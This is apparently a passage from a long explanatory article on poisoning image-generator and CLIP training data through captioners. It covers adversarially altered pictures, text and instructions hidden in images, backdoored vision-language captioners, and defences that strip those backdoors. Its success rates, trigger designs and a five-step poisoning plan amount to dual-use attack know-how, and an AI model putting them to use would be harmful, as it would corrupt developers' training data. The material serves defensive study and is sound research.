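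|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 88% | 91% | 95% |

The average mislabelling rate was 72% for LAION Aesthetics and 91% for Photo-Concept-Bucket. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how detailed the pictures are. Photo-Concept-Bucket has many detailed photographs, while images in LAION Aesthetics often show a single object on a plain background, where a change is harder to hide.

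The false captions were about as long as captions for unaltered pictures, at roughly 120 characters, and matched the target picture almost as well as its own caption did. Asking the captioner for a short caption, a very detailed one or one "without speculation" made little difference. Reducing the pixel budget from 16/255 to 2/255 weakened the attack, lowering the false captions' CLIP similarity to the target picture from 96% to about 60% of the similarity achieved by the target's own caption.

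*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the image encoder is the weak part. It reports that attacks meant to produce a specific caption succeeded almost every time on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder. Encoders trained to resist altered images suppressed the attacks without ruining the captions.

### What the false captions did to image generators

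To test the effect on training, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three image generators using the same set-up as in their mismatched-caption tests, including 125 poisons per concept. They then prompted each model for ten pictures of each targeted concept and used CLIP to sort every picture into one of 100 categories. They counted the attack as successful whenever CLIP chose a category other than the one in the prompt.

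With pictures from Photo-Concept-Bucket and captions from CogVLM, the success rate was 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the altered pictures did more damage than ordinary photos the researchers had falsely captioned by hand (95% compared with 85%). They suspect that the altered pixels increase the training loss and so lead to larger updates. But the two kinds of poison were about equally effective on SDXL (94% and 93%) and FLUX (99% and 100%), so any advantage may be specific to the older model. For a developer, it is more useful to know that a false caption does about as much harm whether the attacker or the captioner writes it.

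Smaller numbers of poisons also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Mislabelled pictures per concept | Poisoning success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

Most of the damage came from the first 50 poisoned images. A defence that removed half of 125 poisoned images would still leave about 62, enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time.

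Wu and colleagues also trained a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 images captioned by LLaVA. With 500 mislabelled pictures per concept, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

### Why a large training run could be harder to poison

The fine-tuning sets were small and heavily poisoned. A quarter of the 12,500 pairs were false, with 125 for each of 25 targeted concepts. If the rest were spread evenly over all 100 concepts, each targeted concept had about 94 correct pairs and 125 false ones. The models also trained on the same pairs many times. Stable Diffusion 2.1 used each one about 100 times over 5,000 steps of 256 pairs. These conditions are realistic for someone who fine-tunes a model on a small scraped collection, but a common concept in a web-scale dataset can have thousands of correct pictures.

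The from-scratch run is closer to that situation, since only 2.5% of its pairs were false. But it is a single run, and the 97% is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues give no failure rate for a clean model trained the same way. Their model trained for only about five passes over 500,000 pictures, and a model trained so briefly might often fail to draw the requested concept even without poison.

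The measure of success has a similar weakness, because it shows that the cat is missing but not that a statue has replaced it. A model that produced a blur would count as fully poisoned. Wu and colleagues say that the generated pictures often showed the attacker's concept, and their examples support this, but they don't give a rate. Removing the cat is enough for an attacker who only wants to spoil the word "cat", but one who wants to promote a product in place of a competitor's also needs the replacement to appear.

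These counts include only poisons that had already fooled the captioner, so in practice the attacker has to publish extra pictures to allow for failures. If a share $m$ of the pictures gets the false caption, getting 125 poisons takes about $125/m$ pictures, which is 137 at a mislabelling rate of 91% and 174 at 72%. That is little extra work. The failures mostly don't hurt the attack either, because a correctly captioned picture of a statue is ordinary training data.

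Later training might undo some of the damage. In *The Alignment Illusion*, researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a "joker". They then trained it further with a reward based on human preferences, and the attack steadily weakened. In their survey, every image generator with a public technical report since August 2025 had a training stage like this, but the models that Wu and colleagues poisoned did not. The clean training used prompts about jokers, though, and a developer who doesn't know which concept an attacker has chosen may not cover it as well.

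Wu and colleagues did not train a CLIP model on their false captions. A CLIP model trained from scratch should learn from them as it does from any mismatched pair. But if a developer fine-tunes a CLIP model that shares its image encoder with the captioner, the vector for the altered statue image may already be close to those for cats. The pair would then have a low loss, and the model might learn little from it about ordinary statues.

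### Captioners that the attacker can't inspect

The attack described so far requires a copy of the captioner. When Wu and colleagues tried the altered pictures on a different captioner, fewer than 1% were mislabelled as intended. To make the attack work on other captioners, they optimised each picture against eight publicly available image encoders at once, since a change that works on all eight is more likely to work on another.

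This raised the mislabelling rate to 73% for LLaVA and 81% for BLIP-3, but only to 19% for CogVLM. The LLaVA result may overstate how well the attack works on unfamiliar captioners, because four OpenAI CLIP encoders were among the eight, and LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 also use an OpenAI CLIP encoder, according to *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026).

The same method worked on two commercial captioning services whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. Microsoft's Azure AI mislabelled 42% of the pictures and Google's Vertex AI mislabelled 45%. Wu and colleagues then kept only the mislabelled pictures and fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each service's captions. The poisoning success rate was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

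Keeping only the successes is fair, because an attacker can do the same. Microsoft sells captions at $0.60 per 1,000 and Google at $1.50. At the success rates above, an attacker would need about 300 candidates to get 125 working poisons. Testing each candidate five times, the number of queries Wu and colleagues allowed, would cost about $0.90 with Microsoft or $2.25 with Google. An attacker can't run this test on a captioner that a company keeps for internal use, and would have to publish the images without knowing which ones work.

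A bigger reservation is that these experiments used only the four concept pairs with the highest mislabelling rates in the earlier tests. The average for the concepts an attacker would prefer is therefore probably lower.

After Wu and colleagues told Microsoft and Google about the attack, Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. They don't give Microsoft's reasons or any assessment from Google. Microsoft's view makes sense for the captioning service considered alone, because a customer who submits an altered picture gets a wrong description and no one else's data is exposed. But the mistakes harm a developer who trains on a million such descriptions, who may not be the company running the service.

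Altered pictures may also come from people with no interest in sabotage. Wu and colleagues have published the code for their attacks on open captioners, and they plan a separate tool, Hemlock, for artists who want to discourage developers from training on their work. As with Nightshade, a developer's scrape could then include altered pictures even if nobody had targeted its model.

### Newer captioners

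Both captioners and the attacks on them have changed a good deal since these tests. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a slightly altered photo of a pizza led GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe elephants in their natural surroundings.

Two larger studies measured how often this happens. Yuan, Mao and colleagues tested 15 models in the spring (*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026). Jia, Qin and colleagues tested 17, including five recent commercial models in August (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026). Both studies used 1,000 pairs of pictures per model and the same 16/255 pixel budget as Wu and colleagues, and neither had access to the commercial models' internals. The table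 gives the share of pictures for which each study's own attack succeeded.

| Captioner | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | not tested |
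| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 81.2% |

On GPT-5.4, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points between the two studies. This looks like a real improvement in the attack, because both studies also ran an older attack, M-Attack-V2, on the same model and got almost identical results (37.9% and 38.3%). On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newer attack was barely better.

Newer captioners seem to resist a given attack better. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that M-Attack, an earlier method, succeeded 53% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues found a larger drop between the same two models, from 42.9% to 26.8%. Letting a model reason before it answered hardly helped. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 described the wrong picture 46.1% of the time, possibly because the reasoning starts from image features that the attack has altered.

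An attacker has to publish the altered pictures before the developer captions them, perhaps years before, so the captioner may be newer than the pictures. Wu and colleagues used the optimisation technique SSA-CWA to help their pictures fool unfamiliar captioners. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an attack based on that technique succeeded 0% or 1% of the time on 11 of 12 newer models. Wu and colleagues' own attack differed because it combined the technique with eight encoders they chose, but the result suggests that old altered pictures may stop working when a developer switches to a new captioner. A developer who still uses an older open captioner to save money doesn't get this protection.

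The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable with the 42% and 45% for Microsoft and Google. In the newer studies, the captioner describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scores how similar the descriptions are. Jia and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as a success, which roughly means the descriptions share a main subject. A caption that mentions both the pizza and the elephants might pass, whereas Wu and colleagues would have rejected it for naming the pizza. An attack that did nothing can also count as a success. On Gemma 3, an open Google model, four weak attacks succeeded 9–16% of the time despite failing almost everywhere else, so some descriptions were probably similar by chance.

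Neither study trained a downstream model on the captions. Still, judging by Wu and colleagues' results, it doesn't matter much how a false caption was produced, and a success rate of 60–80% would give an attacker plenty of poisons. The compression websites apply to images wouldn't prevent this. In a smaller test on six commercial models, Jia and colleagues' average success rate fell only from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression.

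### Visible patches that change the caption

An attacker who doesn't mind a visible change can alter a small part of the picture more strongly. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) changed 7 of the 577 patches into which BLIP divides a picture, about 1.2% of its area. BLIP then wrote the attacker's chosen caption 94–96% of the time. The method needs full access to the captioner, and the tests used only 50 pictures at a time. But the attacker computes the patches once, from 20 sample photos, and can then add them to any picture.

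Patches like these could bring back the banana backdoor. Recaptioning stops that attack only because the new captions no longer match each other. If the patches make the captioner write "a picture of a banana" every time, the captions match again, and the patches are the only thing the photos have in common. An attacker could also paste on the ordinary checkerboard and use adversarial mislabelling to produce the false captions. Either way, the downstream model trains on patched photos with false captions, as in the original attack. Parekh did not train a downstream model, so this is an inference, but it suggests that an attacker who can fool the captioner doesn't need to control the text.

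Printed designs can have a similar effect. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* added logos designed to make a classifier detect a particular object, then tested the same pictures, unchanged, on captioners such as LLaVA and BLIP-2. The captions mentioned the object as a real part of the scene for 30% of ordinary pictures and 41% of infrared ones. These figures exclude captions that correctly described the object as a printed design, so they count only false captions.

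### Writing in the picture

Putting text in the image is a much simpler way to influence a caption, because it takes no computing and no knowledge of the captioner. The attacker can photograph a statue with a sign next to it, or edit text into an existing photo. The effect on the caption depends on how the captioner uses the words.

| Writing in the statue photo | Caption | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
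| "CAT" | "a statue beside a sign that reads 'CAT'" | The caption is true |
| "CAT" | "a cat beside a stone wall" | The captioner has taken the word as evidence of what the picture shows |
| An instruction to describe a cat | "a cat" | The captioner has followed the attacker's instruction |

Developers want captioners to transcribe text correctly. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 current models and describe their accuracy at reading text in images as nearly perfect. When a caption mentions the statue and quotes the sign, an image generator trained on it learns to draw a sign with "CAT" on it and still associates the word "statue" with the statue.

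Captioners can make the second kind of mistake because of how CLIP-type encoders represent writing. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text in a picture pulls the encoder's output towards the meaning of the word and away from the object. Many vision-language models use such encoders, so the language model may receive features that suggest a cat as well as a statue. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that in the largest test with real photographs, a benchmark called SCAM, misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. Text added digitally had much the same effect as real handwriting.

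These tests typically ask the model to classify the picture or answer a question about it, so a drop in accuracy doesn't give the rate of false captions. A captioner with room for a full sentence can mention both the statue and the sign. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that more powerful models were less easily distracted by added words, though still vulnerable. A captioner small enough to run on a billion pictures may therefore be more at risk than a leading commercial model.

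An attacker also needs to put the same false concept on many pictures, which makes the attack easier to notice. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) notes that anyone checking the pictures would spot a repeated word, and studies attacks that use a different word on each picture. A poisoner could avoid repetition by writing "kitten" on one photo and "tabby" on the next.

### Instructions hidden in the picture

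An attacker has more control over a caption's wording if the captioner follows instructions written in the image. *QuISE* (2026) separates attacks in which a model treats writing as information about the picture from those in which the writing changes what the model does. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind in *Image-based Prompt Injection*. They wrote instructions on everyday photos telling GPT-4-turbo, an old OpenAI model, to ignore the picture and output a fixed string. When the text was bright purple, the model did so in 73–100% of trials, depending on the wording.

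Making the text harder to see reduced the effect. Text in a colour close to the background succeeded at most 64% of the time, and text blended into the picture pixel by pixel succeeded at most 10% of the time. Small print also failed because the model couldn't read it reliably. A captioning pipeline that shrinks every picture before encoding it might therefore remove some hidden instructions by accident.

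These rates probably overstate the danger to a recaptioning pipeline. Nagaraja and colleagues sent the model a picture with no text prompt, so the writing in the picture was its only instruction. A developer's captioner also receives a prompt to describe the picture, and that prompt competes with the attacker's text.

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, came closer to the real task. They combined faint writing with an adversarial perturbation, kept the total change within 16/255, and asked commercial models to caption 100 pictures. The attacker's text was a recommendation unrelated to the picture, such as "Search ICML". One score measured whether the caption resembled a description of a sign with those words, and the other whether it resembled the attacker's sentence itself.

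| Captioner | Resembles a description of the text | Resembles the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 | 8% | 7% |

The columns don't clearly distinguish between the captioner transcribing the attacker's sentence and being misled. A caption passed if a language model gave it a similarity score above 0.3, and a caption that quoted the sentence could probably pass both tests. On GPT-4o, the average score for the attacker's sentence was only 0.34, even though 74% of captions passed. When Ding and colleagues used the same method to force a fixed answer to a question, the success rate was 82% and the average score was 0.82, which suggests that most successful answers were nearly exact. In captioning, many successes were probably partial, with the attacker's words mixed into a longer description.

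One test isn't enough to judge a captioner. Claude 4.5 was by far the most resistant to hidden writing, but later Claude models were among the easiest to fool with altered pictures in the tests by Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact because the versions differ, but resistance to hidden writing doesn't seem to protect a captioner from images altered so that their features match those of a different picture.

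An attacker who wants "cat" in the caption gains little from hidden writing, because a picture of a cat works well as a target. Hidden writing is more useful for text that no picture would naturally produce, such as a slogan, a web address or a trigger phrase. Someone who wanted to plant the trigger word "zx" in captions of boats could hide it in the pixels instead of painting it on the hull. A caption that only quoted the hidden text would still put the trigger into the training data, so accurate transcription helps this attack.

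## Captioners that have been backdoored

Altered pictures and hidden writing exploit weaknesses that a captioner already has, but an attacker who can influence the captioner's training can add a new weakness. The captioner then describes ordinary pictures correctly and writes a false caption only when a picture contains the attacker's trigger. Discarding the alt-text does not protect against this, because the false captions come from the developer's own model.

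### How the backdoor gets in

Developers usually build a captioner from published parts (an image encoder, a language model and the small network that connects them) and fine-tune it on a few thousand to a few hundred thousand captioned pictures. An attacker can add poisoned examples to that data, or privately fine-tune a captioner and publish the weights for others to download.

In both cases, training lowers a loss of this form:

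$$
L=\sum_{\text{clean}}-\log P(t\mid i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{poisoned}}-\log P(t'\mid i')
$$

Here $i$ is an ordinary picture with its true caption $t$, and $i'$ is a picture with the trigger, paired with the attacker's caption $t'$. An attacker who only supplies data has to accept the developer's normal training, in which $\lambda=1$, but one who publishes model weights can choose a larger $\lambda$. In one test in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), poison made up about 1% of the data. The attack never succeeded at the lowest weight tried, and always succeeded when the poison had 1,000 times that weight.

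Most of this research uses false captions, although Shadowcast and CBV show that poisons with true captions can also work.

Any part of the captioner can carry a backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, tested this on the open model LLaVA-1.5 with an attack meant to make it describe the Mona Lisa whenever a small patch of noise appeared. The attack worked 86% of the time when training changed only the image encoder, 60% when it changed only the language model and connecting network, and 98% when it changed all three.

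Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. The backdoored LLaVA models scored about 75 on a standard question-answering test, compared with 77 before fine-tuning. Their captions were closer to human-written ones than the original model's were, because the clean examples had taught them the style of the test captions. A developer choosing between these models by captioning score would therefore have picked a backdoored one.

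### What the attacker does next

If the goal is again an image generator that draws statues instead of cats, the attack has five steps.

1. The attacker plants pictures in the captioner's fine-tuning data that carry a trigger and have captions about cats.
2. The developer fine-tunes the captioner, finds nothing wrong and starts captioning pictures from the web.
3. The attacker posts photos of statues with the trigger on them. The alt-text can be anything.
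4. The captioner writes "a grey cat on a stone wall" for each one.
5. The image generator trains on the statues with those captions.

If the downstream model is CLIP, it may also learn to associate the trigger with cats, as it did with the checkerboard patch and bananas. The attacker would then have a backdoor in both models.

### Which triggers work

*BackdoorVLM* tested 12 attack methods on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The fine-tuning set had 20,000 clean examples, so a poisoning rate of about 1% meant 200 poisoned ones.

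Triggers in the text were the most reliable. At 1%, adding a word or sentence to the user's instruction made LLaVA describe the Mona Lisa at least 98% of the time. Someone who posts pictures can't normally use such a trigger, because the developer writes the captioner's instructions. But if the captioner also reads the alt-text, that person could put the trigger there. None of these experiments tested that, but it is another reason to be wary of recaptioning conditioned on alt-text.

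Triggers in the picture needed more poisoned data. The table shows how often three of these triggers worked on LLaVA for each of three goals: calling cars bananas, describing the Mona Lisa, and adding a fixed sentence to an otherwise normal answer.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Cars called bananas | Mona Lisa | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise | 1% | 17.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
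| Small patch of noise | 5% | 71.7% | 65.4% | 98.3% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 1% | 70.2% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 5% | 77.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Faint stripes over the whole picture | 1% | 25.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Faint stripes over the whole picture | 5% | 68.3% | 92.3% | 99.8% |

*BackdoorVLM* concludes that all the image triggers became consistently effective at about 5%. Most of the results fit this description, but the lowest success rate was 65%, and the 5% test covered only these three triggers on one model. At 1%, the faint cartoon was much less effective on Qwen2.5-VL, where it made the model call cars bananas 36% of the time.

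Even 65% would be enough for someone poisoning a dataset, who would need to post about 190 pictures to get 125 false captions. It would be harder to get 1,000 poisoned examples into a captioner's fine-tuning set of about 20,000. Though only 1,000 files, they would make up a large share of the data, about 5%, and a developer who assembles the set from well-known collections might never use any of them. An attacker is more likely to use a shared dataset or a tampered captioner than to rely on a web scrape.

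### Several triggers in one captioner

An attacker may want one captioner to produce several different false captions. Planting several ordinary triggers together often fails because the model confuses them. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapted an attack that uses fake reflections as triggers and planted four of them in LLaVA-1.5. When shown a trigger, the model gave the false answer meant for it about half the time, and a false answer meant for one of the other three nearly as often.

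Their own method designs the triggers together before any poisoning. It adjusts each one so that the image encoder puts all pictures with that trigger close together, far from normal pictures and pictures with the other triggers. Fine-tuning then only has to attach a caption to each group. With four triggers, the attack succeeded 96–99% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-v2, another open model. The attacker needs a copy of the image encoder but no control over the fine-tuning.

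In the four-trigger tests, triggers designed using one photo collection worked at least 98% of the time on another, so an attacker can add them to new photos. They also survived JPEG compression, blurring and random cropping, with success rates of 95–97% on LLaVA, but the researchers had designed the triggers to withstand those changes and applied the same changes to the training pictures. A website that processes uploaded pictures in some other way might weaken the triggers more.

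Wang and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned examples with the detector that Huang and colleagues built for CLIP training data. Removing the 20% of examples that the detector rated most suspicious barely affected the attack, which still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Captioners that stop mentioning cats

The ordinary content of a picture sets off both attacks that Shen and colleagues describe, so the attacker doesn't have to add a trigger or post anything.

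One backdoor attack makes the captioner insert a chosen phrase whenever a particular object is clearly visible. With dogs as the trigger, LLaVA inserted the phrase 96–100% of the time, depending on the dataset. Cleaning the pictures doesn't help, since they contain nothing to remove. If 1% of a billion web pictures showed dogs, about 10 million captions could contain the attacker's phrase.

The other attack suppresses a word, such as "cat". During training, the attacker adds a layer whose units stand for visual features such as "pointed ears" or "long tail". The attacker finds the units most closely linked to "cat", trains the captioner to behave as if they were switched off, and then deletes the layer. The finished captioner has the same structure as before, and this stage of training uses no captions that mention cats.

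On COCO, the word "cat" disappeared from 98.9% of the captions in which a clean model had used it. That sounds like a captioner that leaves cats out, but it usually named something else. A language model sorted the 174 successful cases as follows:

| What happened to "cat" | Captions |
|---|---|
| Replaced by something else, such as "dog" | 126 |
| Replaced by a synonym, such as "kitten" | 26 |
| Left out altogether | 22 |

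Synonyms are correct, so the true success rate is nearer 84%. The attack did worse when trained on smaller datasets, at 34% and 71%. It also lowered the standard measure of caption quality on COCO from 138 to 119 and, in another test, made the captioner much less likely to mention mice and teddy bears. A developer might notice changes like these, particularly if they could compare the captioner with the original model. The attacker has to control the training, so this is a danger mainly for developers who download a finished captioner.

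The 22 real omissions would be the hardest to catch. If a captioner writes "a dog on a sofa" for a picture of a cat, anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. A caption like "a sofa with a red blanket" is accurate, and it looks normal because all captions leave things out. It may still get a reasonable CLIP similarity score. The pattern appears only across many pictures. If 1% of a dataset shows cats and a reviewer reads 1,000 captions, only about ten would be for pictures with a cat, and the reviewer would have to notice that those ten captions hardly ever mention it.

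A false object in a caption also gives the downstream model an incorrect example to learn from, while an omission removes a correct one. The omission is then hard to tell from an innocent fault, because the model seems to have learned little about cats, which could happen for many reasons unrelated to an attack.

### Choosing the false caption later

In most backdoor attacks, the attacker has to choose the false caption before the captioner is trained. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by teaching the captioner a general rule. When a small picture appears in the corner of a larger one, the captioner describes only the small picture. The poisoned examples show many different small pictures, so the model learns the rule instead of memorising particular captions. After training, the attacker can choose any caption, find or generate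 a picture that fits it, and replace the visible inset with a faint perturbation that the image encoder represents similarly.

With changes limited to 16/255 per colour value, hidden triggers made LLaVA-1.6 produce captions it had never been trained on 86% of the time. The rates for Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2 were 78–82%. Two older attacks that tie each trigger to a fixed caption, including a version of MTAttack with ten triggers, succeeded at least 97% of the time on captions chosen in advance but never on new ones. The poisoned LLaVA scored almost the same as a clean model on two general benchmarks, GQA and MME.

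The control experiment is important for interpreting these numbers. The researchers also showed the pictures to a model that nobody had poisoned:

| Trigger in the corner | Poisoned LLaVA-1.6 | Unpoisoned LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible small picture | 92% | 43% |
| Hidden perturbation (16/255) | 86% | 2% |

An unpoisoned captioner described the visible inset 43% of the time, so much of the attack's success with visible insets doesn't depend on the backdoor. Even without an attack, a captioner may describe the wrong part of screenshots, collages and pictures with thumbnails, which are common on the web. The hidden version, however, hardly ever worked without the backdoor.

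It's less clear how much this attack adds to what an attacker can already do. Wu and colleagues got the captions they wanted from unpoisoned open captioners 71–93% of the time under the same pixel limit. If the attacker has a copy of the captioner's image encoder, poisoning the captioner first may not be worth the effort. The backdoor would be more useful against a captioner that the attacker can't inspect. Lin and colleagues' triggers, made using several encoders at once, worked 74–80% of the time on three models, while Wu and colleagues' transferred pictures worked 19–81% of the time. The two studies measured success differently, so the comparison is rough.

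The attack does need false captions in the fine-tuning data, and Lin and colleagues leave a clean-label version to future work.

### Which parts of the chain have been tested

*BackdoorVLM*, Wang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues all show that a poisoned captioner can describe ordinary pictures well and still write the attacker's text. Wu and colleagues provide good evidence for the final step, in which image generators are trained on a captioner's false captions. However, their captioner had not been backdoored, and the pictures had instead been altered to make it write false captions.

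None of the four studies of backdoored captioners trained a downstream model on the resulting captions. Those captions should still poison a downstream model, since it trains on the picture and the caption and has no information about why the caption is wrong. Going by Wu and colleagues' results, 50 false captions per concept would spoil a fine-tuned image generator's pictures of that concept about 80% of the time.

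The trigger is the main uncertainty. Wu and colleagues' poisoned pictures had no common pattern that a person could see, while a backdoored captioner needs one in every picture. An image generator might learn to draw statues with a patch in the corner, which would make the attack easier to spot. A CLIP model might connect the patch with cats but still recognise ordinary statues correctly. It is also uncertain how easily an outsider could poison the fine-tuning data, because the researchers added the poison themselves.

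### Removing the backdoor

If a developer suspects that a captioner has a backdoor, the simplest way to try to clean it is to fine-tune it further on clean data, but this often fails. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL, their backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time after fine-tuning on twice as much clean data as they had used to plant it.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a more precise method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They compared how fine-tuning changes a model's weights with and without poisoned data. Most of the change went in similar directions in both cases, within about 30 degrees. But a few directions in the poisoned model were more than 70 degrees away from any in the clean one, and the backdoor depended on them.

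To find them, the developer briefly fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on 64 clean examples and compares the two sets of changes. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and $W$ is the suspect version, the repaired matrix is

$$
W_{\text{clean}}=W-(W-W_0)\,DD^{\top}
$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions more than 50 degrees from the clean ones. Multiplying the change by $DD^{\top}$ keeps only the part along those directions, which the formula then subtracts. The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one graphics card.

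The table shows attack success on LLaVA-1.5 when captioning COCO pictures.

| Trigger | Before | After more clean fine-tuning | After removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Faint cartoon over the picture | 97.9% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Slight warping | 98.6% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Invisible encoded message | 98.4% | 83.6% | 0% |
| Patch, planted with TrojVLM | 100% | 96.1% | 0% |
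| Patch, planted with VLOOD | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0% |

TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks designed for vision-language models, insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption. The method also reduced the success rate of all six attacks on Qwen3-VL to 0%. Caption quality stayed about the same or improved in most cases. The choice of directions matters, because removing the same number at random worked much less well and left the noise patch with an average success rate of 71%.

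These results are impressive, but every attack in the table made the model write the same phrase, "you have been hacked lol". Someone poisoning a dataset would want captions that look ordinary, such as ones about cats. The method also removed a backdoor from a CLIP image classifier, which suggests it isn't limited to strange phrases, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on the programmable backdoor. That attack teaches the model to describe a small picture, which is close to normal captioning, so the directions it uses might be harder to tell apart from clean ones. Lin and colleagues found that other defences worked poorly against it. Flipping a picture, or shrinking and padding it, cut the success rate of a standard patch backdoor from 99.8% to 0%, but their hidden trigger still worked about 86% of the time.

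The method also needs the original weights $W_0$, which a developer who fine-tuned a public model has but someone who downloaded a finished captioner may not. The method assumes that these weights are clean, because a backdoor already in $W_0$ wouldn't show up in $W-W_0$.

Other defences leave the weights unchanged and act each time the captioner receives a picture. SRD, a 2025 method that Yang and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning to choose disruptive changes to the input. Yang and colleagues tested two other defences of this kind, PurMM and CleanSight. Both stopped the noise patch completely, but TrojVLM still succeeded 50% of the time against PurMM and 12% against CleanSight. These defences also add computation to every caption, which matters to a developer with a billion pictures. Yang and colleagues estimate that cleaning the weights once takes less total computation than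 PurMM after 16 pictures, and less than CleanSight after 68.

### Recaptioning the captioner's own training data

Most of these backdoors depend on false captions in the fine-tuning data, so recaptioning that data seems an obvious remedy. It would work for the same reason it works on alt-text.

The captioner that writes the new captions could have a backdoor of its own. If a share $\rho$ of the fine-tuning images carries this older captioner's trigger, and it writes the false caption for a share $s$ of those images, then a share $\rho s$ of the new captioner's training data has false captions. With $\rho=5\%$ and the success rates from *BackdoorVLM*, the noise patch that turns cars into bananas would leave 3.6% of the data with false captions, and the faint cartoon that produces the Mona Lisa would leave 4.9%. If the attacker had written the captions directly, the share would be 5%. A strong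 backdoor could therefore pass from one captioner to the next with little loss.

An older captioner's backdoor can pass to a new captioner only if pictures with the trigger reach the new one's fine-tuning set. An attacker would have to place them there, which is difficult if the developer chooses the pictures carefully. The attacker doesn't need to do this if the backdoor responds to ordinary objects. If the older captioner calls cats dogs, every normal photo of a cat that it captions trains the new one to make the same mistake.

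Recaptioning with a third model doesn't solve the problem, because that model could also be backdoored. At some point, people have to write or check the captions. This is affordable for a captioner's fine-tuning data, as Meta showed when it hired annotators to edit the captions of about 23,000 pictures, but not for the data used to train the captioner's other parts. LLaVA's image encoder, for example, comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text taken directly from the web.

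## Errors and biases that a captioner spreads through a dataset

A captioner that nobody has attacked still makes mistakes, and it tends to repeat them on similar images. Alt-text has many errors too, but they come from millions of people with different habits. Recaptioning replaces their captions with one model's, so a developer can remove every attacker's caption and still train on thousands of captions that repeat the same mistake.

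### The same mistake 20,000 times

Suppose a dataset has 1 million photos of doctors, and 2% of the captions are wrong. The effect of those 20,000 false captions depends on how they are distributed.

| How the 20,000 errors fall | Photos affected by each mistake | Share of those photos with that mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Web authors make 1,000 different mistakes | Any of the 1 million | 0.002% |
| The captioner calls women men, at random | Any of the 1 million | 2% |
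| The captioner calls women men when they wear surgical masks | 25,000 | 80% |

Overall caption accuracy is 98% in all three cases, so a developer who measures only that can't tell them apart. In the first case, no single mistake is common enough for CLIP to learn. In the second, correct captions outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. In the third, a model is likely to learn that masked surgeons are men.

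The share of similar pictures with the same false caption is a better guide to the damage than the raw count. The count here is 160 times the 125 poisons per concept that spoiled Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned image generators, but it won't do 160 times the damage, because those poisons outnumbered the correct pictures of each concept. In the expired-domain attack, all 1,000 false captions for a target belonged to one picture, which had no correct captions to compete with them. Nightshade needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean data on a concept, the same share as here, but the attacker had optimised each one to do more harm than an ordinary false caption.

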